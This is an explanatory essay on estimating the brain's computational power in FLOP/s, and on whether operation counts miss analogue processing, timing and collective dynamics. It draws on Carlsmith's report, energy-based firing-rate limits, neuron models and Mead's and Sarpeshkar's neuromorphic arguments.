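# Do operation counts miss what makes the brain efficient? Analogue processing, timing and collective dynamics in estimates of machine equivalence

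## What an operation count of the brain measures

An operation count estimates how much computation a human brain does, in units that also apply to computers. It is the number of signals that pass between the brain's cells each second, multiplied by the number of arithmetic operations assigned to each signal, which gives a speed in operations per second. Forecasters have used such speeds to guess when computers will reach machine equivalence, the point at which a computer has enough computing power to do what a human brain does. People disagree about what machine equivalence should cover, and the count depends on the definition used.

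It is fairly settled that the brain runs on roughly 12 to 20 watts, but estimates of how much computation it does on that power differ widely. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the equivalent of 10^18 mathematical operations per second on 20 watts, and says the Frontier supercomputer needs 20 megawatts to reach the same speed. The builders of DeepSouth, a brain-inspired computer at Western Sydney University, give a much lower figure. According to Live Science's *Intel unveils largest-ever AI 'neuromorphic computer' that mimics the human brain*, they put their machine at 228 trillion (2.28 × 10^14) "synaptic operations" per second, a synapse being a junction between two brain cells, and called this equivalent to the human brain's rate.

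The two figures differ by a factor of about 4,400. They count different things, so both could be right, but only if each signal at a synapse stands for several thousand arithmetic operations. One side of the dispute thinks the brain does comparatively few operations and uses little energy on each, while the other thinks it does a great many, most of which are left out when only signals are counted.

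Neither figure is a measurement. When a reader asked how anyone had measured the 10^18, Advait Madhavan, who wrote the post, replied that published estimates range from 10^15 to 10^18 and come from back-of-the-envelope calculations. The brain would perform a million times more operations per watt than Frontier at the top of that range, but only a thousand times more at the bottom.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

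The brain holds around 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A neuron has a main body, branches (dendrites) that receive most of its inputs, and a long fibre (the axon) that carries its output away. The axon divides at its far end, and each tip meets another cell at a synapse, where a very narrow gap separates the two.

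A membrane encloses the whole cell, and pumps in it move ions (electrically charged atoms) in and out, so that the inside sits at a different voltage from the outside. This difference, the membrane potential, is about −70 millivolts at rest. Inputs push it up or down, and if it climbs to a threshold near −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the neuron produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon. A spike that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of chemical messengers, which cross the gap and open channels in the receiving cell, shifting its membrane potential slightly. The size and direction of the shift differ from synapse to synapse, and modellers usually summarise them in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and most neuroscientists think learning consists largely of such changes.

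The brain uses both digital and analogue signals. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo describes the spike as a digital signal. At any given moment a neuron either fires or doesn't, and its spikes all have about the same size and shape, which helps them travel long distances reliably. The neuron's dendrites, however, may combine thousands of inputs as continuously varying voltages, some raising the membrane potential and some lowering it. Charge accumulates on the membrane, and the accumulated charge is the sum of the inputs. This is analogue processing, in which the physics of a continuously variable quantity carries out the operation. Some neurons, including most of those in the retina, never spike and pass on graded signals instead.

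*Of Brains and Computers* (Rabaey, 2022) makes the same distinction between data, which travel as spikes, and the processing inside the neuron, which is mostly analogue. An operation count takes its unit from the spikes, the digital part. It can include the analogue part's contribution only through the number of operations the estimator assigns to each spike, and much of the disagreement about these counts is over that number.

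### From spikes to FLOP/s

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The main source on brain estimates is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. For scale, it lists the V100, a graphics chip of the time, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for about $1 billion.

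Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain involves a translation, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and conclude that 100,000 are enough. That wouldn't show that 80,000 are too few, and there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is really equal to. Similarly, an operation count of the brain is a claim that a given number of FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do the brain's tasks. It also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data around, and a shortage of either could leave a machine with plenty of FLOP/s idle.

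The standard count starts from the synaptic event, the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Carlsmith takes the number of synapses in the brain to be between 10^14 and 10^15, from 1,000 to 10,000 for each neuron, and the average neuron to fire between 0.1 and 1 times per second (0.1 to 1 hertz, or Hz). Then:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10^13 synaptic events per second

10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 10^15 synaptic events per second

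The simplest conversion counts each synaptic event as one FLOP, on the reasoning that a spike adds the synaptic weight to the membrane potential, and an addition is one operation. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Counting ten or a thousand operations per event would multiply the estimate by the same factor.

The synapse count is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) uses a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. With his figures for its area and thickness, this gives about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex alone. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) describes a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex with about 150 million synapses. At that density, the whole cortex would have only about 7 × 10^13. One cubic millimetre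 is limited evidence about a whole cortex, and the density may well vary between regions, but a nearly fivefold disagreement over a basic anatomical quantity is a reason for caution about the precision of brain estimates quoted to two significant figures.

### How often neurons fire

The assumed firing rate can change the estimate much more. At 100 Hz, the same synapses produce 10^16 to 10^17 events per second, 100 to 1,000 times the standard count. Carlsmith found rates around 100 Hz in several older estimates and thought them too high. Some neurons in slices of human cortex can sustain over 300 spikes per second, but this doesn't show that the whole brain averages anything close to that.

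Some sources still use high firing rates. A NIST page about an artificial synapse puts the average nerve cell's rate at about 50 firings per second. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, include a calculation from maximum firing rates of 1,000 to 2,000 Hz, which yields between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Their preferred figure, which they derive from simulated clusters of neurons, is higher, at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A maximum rate is the wrong quantity to use because a count of events across all synapses needs the average over all neurons, including inactive ones.

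Recordings from living brains usually show firing rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz, and these may be overestimates because electrodes detect active cells more easily than quiet ones. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. The experts he spoke to tended to use rates of 1 to 10 Hz.

Energy offers a check that does not depend on which cells an electrode happens to find. Spikes cost fuel, and the supply of fuel is known. Lennie began with the rate at which human cortex consumes glucose and converted it into molecules of ATP, the compound that cells use to carry energy. He subtracted what the cortex spends on upkeep and on holding its membranes at their resting potential. About 3.9 × 10^20 ATP molecules per minute remained to pay for the ion movements that spikes cause. Each spike uses 2.2 × 10^9 of them, and the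 cortex has 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, so:

3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

He then repeated the calculation with parameters that all tend to lower the estimated energy per spike, and got 0.94 spikes per second. At an average of 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. At 100, it would use 79 times its normal amount. The brain's total works out at around 20 watts in his figures, and the cortex accounts for about 44 per cent of that, so it would draw some 700 watts.

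Lennie's figure of 0.16 Hz is open to dispute. He scaled it up from an analysis of energy use in rat neurons, and it covers only the cortex, which has fewer than a quarter of the brain's neurons. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, reworked his calculation and combined it with other evidence to reach a best guess of 0.1 to 2 Hz for the whole brain. But for the brain-wide average to be 100 Hz, the energy argument would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred, and nobody has pointed to an error of that size. An average of 10 Hz is harder to rule out, and would add one order of magnitude to the top of the standard count.

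Individual neurons can still fire quickly. The same energy supply could support a burst of ten spikes in a fifth of a second in about one cortical neuron in 312, with the rest silent. Lennie's average firing rate and synapse density imply about 5 × 10^13 synaptic events per second in the cortex. He also assumes that half of the spikes arriving at synapses release no transmitter, so fewer events would affect the receiving cell.

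An estimate can also be large without any assumption about firing rates. Many simulations update every synapse at a fixed time step, commonly a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, so at firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz this choice of software reduces the number of updates by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The survey by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), to which Madhavan referred his questioner, lists 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, a figure that appears to be based on fixed time steps. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the spread in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17, attributes it to the lack of a canonical answer to how much a brain computes, and adopts 10^16 as a working value.

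### Three claims about computational leverage

People who think operation counts miss something sometimes say that the brain has computational leverage, meaning that it gets more out of its parts than the count indicates. The claim has at least three possible meanings, with very different consequences for the estimate.

It can mean that the brain computes functions that no digital machine could compute. If so, the count would be worthless, since no number of FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith assumes the opposite without defending it, and notes that the assumption is widely shared but that some writers, the physicist Roger Penrose among them, reject it. The mere fact that neurons use continuous voltages gives this claim little help. Luo puts the precision of most quantities in the nervous system at one part in 100 at best, because of biological noise, and seven bits are enough to tell 128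 levels apart. (Storing a voltage is of course easier than working out what it will do next.)

A more modest version is that a digital computer needs many operations to reproduce the brain's processes to a stated accuracy. This claim could raise an operation count by a lot, depending largely on the accuracy required. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) puts a fruit fly's brain at 10^9 FLOP/s with very simple model neurons, and at 1.2 × 10^15 with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, a type of model that tracks the ion currents through the membrane. The second figure looks like a mistake. It multiplies the 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s needed for one such neuron by the operations of the entire simple network, when the number of neurons would seem to be the right multiplier. With the 140,000 neurons that Hackaday gives for the fly, the product is about 1.7 × 10^11. Even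 then, the detailed simulation needs more than a hundred times as many operations as the simple one for the same brain. For a human brain, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives requirements from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

The claim can instead be about the energy, space and time that given hardware needs to carry out a given computation. A dendrite needs very little of these to sum its inputs because charges add up on their own. A conventional chip has to fetch a weight from memory, move it to an arithmetic unit and add it there. The computation may still be one addition in both cases, so an advantage of this sort can be enormous and leave the operation count unchanged. It would affect the size, price and electricity bill of a machine equivalent to the brain.

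The second and third claims are easy to confuse because both make the brain look impressive next to a supercomputer. Madhavan's comparison with Frontier is about the resources needed to carry out operations, but the size of the brain's advantage depends on the operation count assumed for it. Anyone who sets that count at 10^18 because detailed simulations require so much computation is counting the work of simulating the brain as work the brain does.

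### Why a high simulation cost can mislead

Hurricanes show what is wrong with that step. Forecasters need supercomputers to predict them. Motherboard's *surfing the many models of hurricane prediction* mentions one such machine, Oak Ridge's Jaguar, with a top speed of 2.33 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a little more than twice the upper end of the standard count for a human brain. That does not make a hurricane a computer of that speed. It cannot sort a list or multiply two numbers. There is no way to give it a problem, and we can learn from its behaviour only what that hurricane will do next. The number of operations needed to simulate it also depends on how detailed the model is. A finer grid takes more operations, a model of individual droplets takes still more, and there is no obvious place to stop before reaching the molecules.

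The same holds for machines that undoubtedly compute. Simulating the currents in every transistor of a pocket calculator while it adds two numbers takes vastly more operations than the one addition the calculator performs. Its useful computation is whatever its user could get instead from another device that gives the same answers.

Unlike a hurricane, a brain evolved to process information. Some of the physical detail that takes many operations to simulate may therefore contribute to that processing, so an estimate can't leave all of it out. Carlsmith proposes a test: a process inside a cell matters to the brain's tasks only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. Reproducing a neuron's internal voltages might take a million operations per second, even if a fairly simple rule predicts when the neuron fires. In that case, the count should use the simple rule. If no simple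 rule predicts the firing well enough, the count has to be higher.

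## The case that operation counts are enough

Carlsmith's test is also the start of an argument for trusting operation counts. Suppose a surgeon replaced one of your neurons with a device that received the same inputs and sent the same outputs at the same moments. The neighbouring cells would get the same signals as before, so your behaviour wouldn't change, whatever chemistry had gone on inside the original. If the surgeon did this for every cell that contributes to behaviour, the result could perform all of the brain's tasks. A model therefore only has to reproduce the signalling.

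Carlsmith, who first met the idea through Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, splits the signalling into four parts and adds up what each would cost a computer:

total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signals

Synaptic transmission is the effect of an arriving spike on the receiving cell. Firing decisions convert all those effects into the cell's own spikes. Learning covers the changes experience makes to both, and the last term covers everything else cells send each other, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue.

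This narrows down what a model has to reproduce, but it doesn't guarantee a low operation count. Several experts suggested to Carlsmith that a neuron can't be doing anything very elaborate, because it takes in and puts out so few bits. He replies that a short input can require an enormous amount of computation. RSA-240, a product of two primes about 800 bits long, took about 900 years of processor time to factor, and by a rough estimate a neuron receives far more than that, 10,000 to 100,000 bits, every second. The case for a low count therefore needs separate evidence that a neuron's outputs are simple to compute from its inputs.

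### Synaptic transmission

Carlsmith budgets between 1 and 100 FLOP for each synaptic event. With 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, that gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The upper figure allows for processes that a single addition misses. For example, the channels that a spike opens take some milliseconds to close, so the spike's effect on the membrane potential changes over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allots 40 FLOP to this. Synapses are also unreliable. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019) reports that only about 20 per cent of spikes trigger any release of transmitter, and that nobody has fully explained why. (Open Philanthropy wrote up these interviews itself, so the wording is not the experts' own.) Carlsmith expects that imitating the randomness would take little computation, since it seems to follow a simple probability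 distribution that a computer can easily sample from. De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist in Okinawa, considers it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

Adam Marblestone, who was at Google DeepMind when Carlsmith consulted him, holds a middle position. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020), he accepts 1 FLOP per event as a low estimate, but his best guess is 10 to 100. He thinks a synapse's response might depend on its recent spikes, the concentrations of different ions and which other chemicals are present, so that it behaves like a small machine with dozens of possible states. Thousands of FLOP per event would seem very strange to him, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is noisy. At Carlsmith's event rates, Marblestone's best guess gives 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

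### Firing decisions

Firing decisions can add substantially to the operation count, even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. The synaptic count includes only the spikes that arrive, at most about one per second at each synapse. A model neuron typically updates its state a thousand times a second or more, whether or not a spike has arrived, and this higher rate roughly offsets the larger number of synapses.

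Carlsmith estimates the compute needed for several models of the neuron, three of which set his range. The simple threshold unit common in artificial neural networks needs the least. It adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The additions are already included in his estimate for synapses, so the rest takes one FLOP.

The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich designed a model that produces realistic patterns of spikes without representing the ion channels behind them. It tracks the membrane potential v, in millivolts, and a recovery variable u that pulls v back down:

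dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

Here t is time in milliseconds and I is the input. Once v passes a threshold, the v² term makes it rise sharply, which starts a spike. When v reaches 30, the program ends the spike by resetting v to c and adding d to u. The larger u makes the next spike harder to trigger, so the model neuron fires more slowly as steady input continues, like the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex. Other choices of a, b, c and d give cells that fire in bursts or at a constant rate.

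The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes how a spike comes about physically. It treats the membrane as a capacitor with currents leaking through it:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance. The three subtracted terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current falls to zero. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows its own differential equation, with rates that depend on V. These equations produce the spike without a separate rule for it. When V rises far enough, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises V further. Then h falls and n rises, both more slowly, which brings V back down.

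| Model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200,000 | about 10^17 |

Simulating a millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1,200 FLOP, 92 times as many as Izhikevich's model. A factor of ten comes from Hodgkin-Huxley's shorter time step. Much of the rest comes from the six exponentials in the rates for m, h and n, which make up half of the 120 FLOP per time step if each exponential takes ten.

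Both of the larger figures come from a 2004 comparison by Izhikevich, in which his own model did very well, and Carlsmith says he hasn't verified them. The amount of computation Hodgkin-Huxley actually needs also depends on the computer, the programming language and the method of integration, as the neuroscientist Eve Marder points out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020). Izhikevich has argued that his two equations differ from a whole class of Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. If he is right, the extra computation, a factor of about 100, goes into describing the biology and doesn't change how the neuron affects its neighbours. Carlsmith takes 10^15 as a reasonable default and thinks 10^17 is probably overkill.

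His main evidence is that fairly simple models already predict real spikes. One review he cites reports that such models reproduced 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, a common type of cortical neuron, when experimenters injected a fluctuating current into the cell body. De Schutter objects that this bypasses the dendrites, where real inputs arrive. Carlsmith agrees that the largest uncertainty about firing decisions lies there. Dong Song and colleagues avoided the artificial current by recording the spikes entering and leaving part of the hippocampus while a rat did a memory task. Their model predicted the output from the input, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95 per cent accuracy. This supports the argument more directly, though 95 per cent is hard to interpret for cells that are silent in most milliseconds.

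### Learning

The estimate so far assumes that synaptic weights stay fixed, which leaves out learning. The classic models of learning are Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the recent activity of the cells on either side of it and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. This calculation runs backwards through the network and takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so it roughly doubles the total. A more complex model gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't erase old ones, and might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning, too, takes no more than 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event. Adding another term of that size makes little difference to a range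 that already spans four orders of magnitude.

He also argues that synapses appear and disappear too slowly to add much to the estimate. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appear or disappear in two weeks. If 5 per cent of 10^15 human synapses turned over every two weeks, there would be about 4 × 10^7 changes per second. Even at a million FLOP per change, the total would be only 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, near the bottom of the range.

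The weak point is that a computer may have to work out whether a synapse should change far more often than the synapse changes. Marblestone mentions a family of rules that strengthen a synapse if both cells were active and dopamine, a chemical associated with reward, was present within the last three seconds or so. The weight might change once an hour. In the meantime, something at the synapse has to record when the two cells were active together, and in some forms of learning a difference of a few milliseconds matters. If a computer had to update every such record each millisecond, learning would require at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is at or above the top of Carlsmith's range.

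A record that only fades needn't be updated until the next spike, when one multiplication gives its current value. This shortcut fails if several variables inside the synapse keep affecting each other between spikes, and neuroscientists don't yet know how much this happens. Carlsmith accepts that slow change doesn't guarantee infrequent updating, and lists learning among the largest uncertainties in his estimate.

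### Slow and diffuse signals

Neurons also release neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of cells respond. These matter to behaviour; one expert source that Carlsmith quotes describes how footsteps at night set the heart pounding and the senses on alert. But they matter to the estimate only if imitating them would add much to the computation already budgeted for synapses.

Carlsmith thinks it wouldn't, mainly because these signals tend to be slow, imprecise and infrequent. Neuropeptides, a large class of them, drift through the fluid between cells and act on receptors whose effects take hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. They usually reach a population of neurons rather than a specific one. At some nerve endings, it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet. If so, a model could track a few concentrations, update them occasionally, and use nearly all its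 arithmetic for the synapses.

Marder doesn't believe the brain's slow and fast processes separate so neatly. As Open Philanthropy records her view, slow processes change what is available to the fast ones, and the fast ones affect the slow ones in turn. You could set the level of a modulator, compute only the fast activity for a while and then adjust the level, but this treats the network as static between adjustments, which it never quite is. Concentration also matters, because the more modulator a cell releases, the further the modulator travels. Marblestone is more sympathetic to the argument from slowness, but still can't rule out that neuropeptides are so numerous, and interact in so many ways, that they require a lot of computation anyway.

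None of this shows that the extra computation is large. A simulation can update a slow variable every millisecond with little extra computation if there is one such variable per neuron rather than one per synapse. The extra computation becomes a problem only if the slow variables are very numerous and closely tied to the fast ones.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, and some clearly help process information. If each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would at most roughly double, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Gap junctions, channels that join two neurons directly, are fast and precise, so the argument from slowness doesn't apply to them. If a model updated them every millisecond, they would have to be around a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to avoid dominating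 the count. Carlsmith leaves gap junctions out mostly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor, which is a fairly weak reason.

### What Carlsmith concludes

Together, the four terms give a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith calls plausible. After considering other methods, including a physical limit based on the brain's energy use, he concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. "More likely than not" still allows a nearly 50 per cent chance that 10^15 is too little. He thinks it unlikely (under 10 per cent) that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

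Carlsmith claims only that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough, not that it is required or equivalent to a brain. Copying the brain's signalling is one method that might need no more than that, and he doesn't try to rule out methods that need less computation, including ones unlike anything in biology.

Copying the brain's signalling may be wasteful, just as simulating a calculator's transistors would be a wasteful way to do arithmetic. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100 graphics chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can do. Simulating individual neurons may likewise be more detailed than necessary. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons mostly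 varies along about ten dimensions, possibly because many unreliable cells jointly represent each quantity, which a digital computer could store once.

The condition about software excludes the computation needed to train a network, because Carlsmith counts trained networks as software. Training a network takes far more computation than running it. In his example, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s would satisfy his estimate even if nobody knew what software would make it do anything of interest.

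### The dispute over the burden of proof

Carlsmith's experts disagreed, and he warns that the way he found them probably favoured people with lower estimates. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, was among those who thought simple models were enough. He believes that something like an integrate-and-fire neuron, which accumulates input and spikes at a threshold, captures what a real neuron contributes to the brain's information processing.

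De Schutter thinks nobody can yet put any limit on the biological detail that might matter. Researchers can't record all the inputs to a single neuron, or stimulate them in any pattern they like, so they have no reliable way to check a simple rule against the real cell. He regards many common simplifications as habits of the field and thinks it is dangerous to simplify a system before you understand it. He also argues that living things accumulate parts with overlapping functions, because if each part of a cell had one unique function, a single mutation could bring down the whole system. This explains why neurons are so complicated, but it may also support leaving some of that detail out of a model, since a program doesn't have to survive mutations and might be able to do without the overlapping parts.

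Marder and Marblestone draw different lessons from the same circuit, a group of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and related animals. Hodgkin-Huxley-type models reproduce its rhythms well. Marblestone infers that the fast computation is understandable, that much of the molecular machinery is there to keep the circuit robust, and that perhaps the whole brain is like that. Marder, who has spent much of her career on the circuit, is more interested in how it moves smoothly from one rhythm to another. A model with three types of ion channel, used to imitate a neuron with eight, tends to change its behaviour abruptly where the animal's would change gradually. She accepts that simplification is possible, but you can't tell whether you have lost something essential unless you know what the circuit is for, and we don't know that for most of the brain.

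Stephen Larson co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet Larson told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour. He suspects that simple models have succeeded mostly where they happen to work, and recommends the most conservative estimate as the default. Marblestone answers that the worm's parameters are very hard to measure. The arithmetic partly supports him. At 1.2 million FLOP/s each, 302 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons need about 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which a laptop can supply, so a shortage of processing power can't explain the failure unless the neurons need far more detailed models than that.

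Eric Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, hasn't heard a convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. Discoveries elsewhere in biology, such as the roles of RNA that doesn't code for proteins, have raised his expectations of what cells can do. He also thinks researchers are too quick to believe that the brain works like whatever is popular in machine learning. He and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every part. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but didn't meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from brain recordings which of the brain's details a model can leave out.

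However, using full detail as the safe default can require much more computation. When programmers simulated a 6502 processor transistor by transistor, their computer needed about a million clock ticks for each tick of the original.

Much of the disagreement comes from experts' different starting points. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that some of it can be left out. Because the evidence is poor, experts tend to stay close to where they started, and several told Carlsmith that their views owed something to gut feeling or to the tradition they trained in.

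Carlsmith separates how to do neuroscience from how to bet on its eventual results. De Schutter's caution is good advice for a laboratory. As a way to estimate FLOP/s, though, it gives no point at which to stop adding detail, like the hurricane models, and the 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom includes estimates as high as 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating the behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith replies that failing to rule out a high requirement doesn't make it the best guess. That seems right, but it supports a central estimate much better than it supports a narrow range around one.

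The simple models have also proved useful in engineering, where artificial networks perform complex tasks with units that do little more than add and apply a threshold. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, finds it hard to describe any function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley model offers a useful property that simpler units lack. Among the objections, Marder's smooth transitions are perhaps the best candidate for such a function, since an animal must keep breathing when it starts to run. It is much less clear whether a program needs anything like ion channels to make such transitions.

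## The case for analogue processing

A digital chip needs a lot of hardware even for simple operations such as adding up inputs and applying a threshold. A textbook 8-bit adder uses a couple of hundred transistors, and a multiplier around 2,000, whereas a neuron adds its inputs on a patch of membrane. Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, built a research programme on this contrast. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he argued that the brain is efficient largely because it uses the physics of its parts to do arithmetic, and that engineers could get the same benefit from silicon.

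Addition is the easiest operation. Joining two wires adds their currents, because the total current flowing into a junction must equal the total flowing out (Kirchhoff's current law). Multiplication can use transistors held below their usual switching voltage, where the current grows exponentially with the voltage at the control terminal. Because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, adding two voltages multiplies the corresponding currents. Ion channels have a similar exponential relationship between voltage and current, since in both cases the current depends on how many charged particles have enough thermal energy to cross a barrier.

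A digital chip uses the same transistors as an analogue chip, but only as switches, and it needs many of them to do what a single transistor could have done. According to Xue's *Recent Development in Analog Computation* (2015), Mead thought this makes digital computers 10^4 times less efficient.

Mead also counted operations. As Carlsmith quotes him, he gave the brain 10^16 synapses, each receiving about ten spikes per second, and concluded that it performs 10^16 "complex operations" per second. Those inputs give 10^17, so one of his numbers must be wrong. The word "complex" matters more than this error because it implies that each event at a synapse does more computation than a single addition.

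### One synapse as a multiplier and filter

Sarpeshkar, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Mead, tried to say how much more. The channels that a spike opens have a total conductance g, which measures how easily ions pass through them. Ohm's law then gives the current:

current = g × (E − V)

V and E have the same meanings as in the Hodgkin-Huxley model. The synapse multiplies the conductance g by the voltage difference V − E without any circuitry for multiplication. A stronger synapse has a larger g, so g also reflects the synaptic weight.

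The channels' slow closing spreads the effect of the spike out in time, and the charge that has built up on the membrane takes longer still to leak away. Together, these two delays turn an abrupt spike into a rounded bump, which for simple synapses has roughly this shape:

response = w × (e^(−t/τ_m) − e^(−t/τ_s))

Here w is the weight, t is the time since the spike arrived, and τ_m and τ_s describe how slowly the membrane and the channels respond. Engineers call this a second-order filter because tracking it takes two variables. It makes inputs that arrive close together add up while older ones fade. A neuron produces this curve as its membrane discharges and its channels close, but a digital chip has to calculate it.

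Sarpeshkar's allowance of 40 FLOP, from his 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*, is for a filter response lasting 20 milliseconds, and he adds one FLOP for the multiplication. Carlsmith isn't sure exactly what the 40 covers, but two operations per millisecond would produce it. Sarpeshkar's total implies about 50 FLOP per synaptic event, which leaves roughly ten for learning:

2.4 × 10^14 synapses × 5 spikes per second = 1.2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second

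1.2 × 10^15 events × 50 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

He presents this estimate as a lower bound. It is near the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, partly because the assumed firing rate is high. With the same number of synapses and 50 FLOP per event, rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz would give 1.2 × 10^15 to 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The 40 FLOP for filtering is easier to dispute than the rest. A synapse has to filter its own input because it has no way to hand the job to anyone else. A program can share the work. If many synapses on a neuron have the same time constants, filtering each input and adding the results gives the same answer as adding the inputs and filtering the total. The program therefore keeps two running variables for the whole neuron. Each arriving spike adds its weight to both, which takes two FLOP. Once per millisecond, the program shrinks both variables, subtracts one from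 the other and multiplies the result by (E − V), which takes about five. For 10^11 neurons and Sarpeshkar's event rate:

2 × 1.2 × 10^15 + 5 × 1,000 × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At 41 FLOP per event, multiplication and filtering would need about 5 × 10^16, roughly 17 times as much. Several types of channel would require several pairs of variables, which adds little. The shortcut fails if each synapse has its own time constants or if its response depends on its recent history. It also assumes that all the inputs arrive at the same electrical point, which is questionable for a neuron with long dendrites. Where the shortcut works, the brain has to repeat most of the filtering in Sarpeshkar's count at every synapse, but a computer doesn't.

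Sarpeshkar's figure for the brain's efficiency depends on the same assumption. In *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems* (2012), he puts it at about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10^-16 joules) per FLOP. Dividing the 12 watts he allows for the brain by 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s gives the same figure. If each event counted as one operation, the brain would use 10 femtojoules per operation and appear 50 times less efficient, although its physics would be unchanged.

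### Why the advantage depends on precision

Mead's argument seems to suggest that all computers should be analogue. They aren't, and the main reason is noise.

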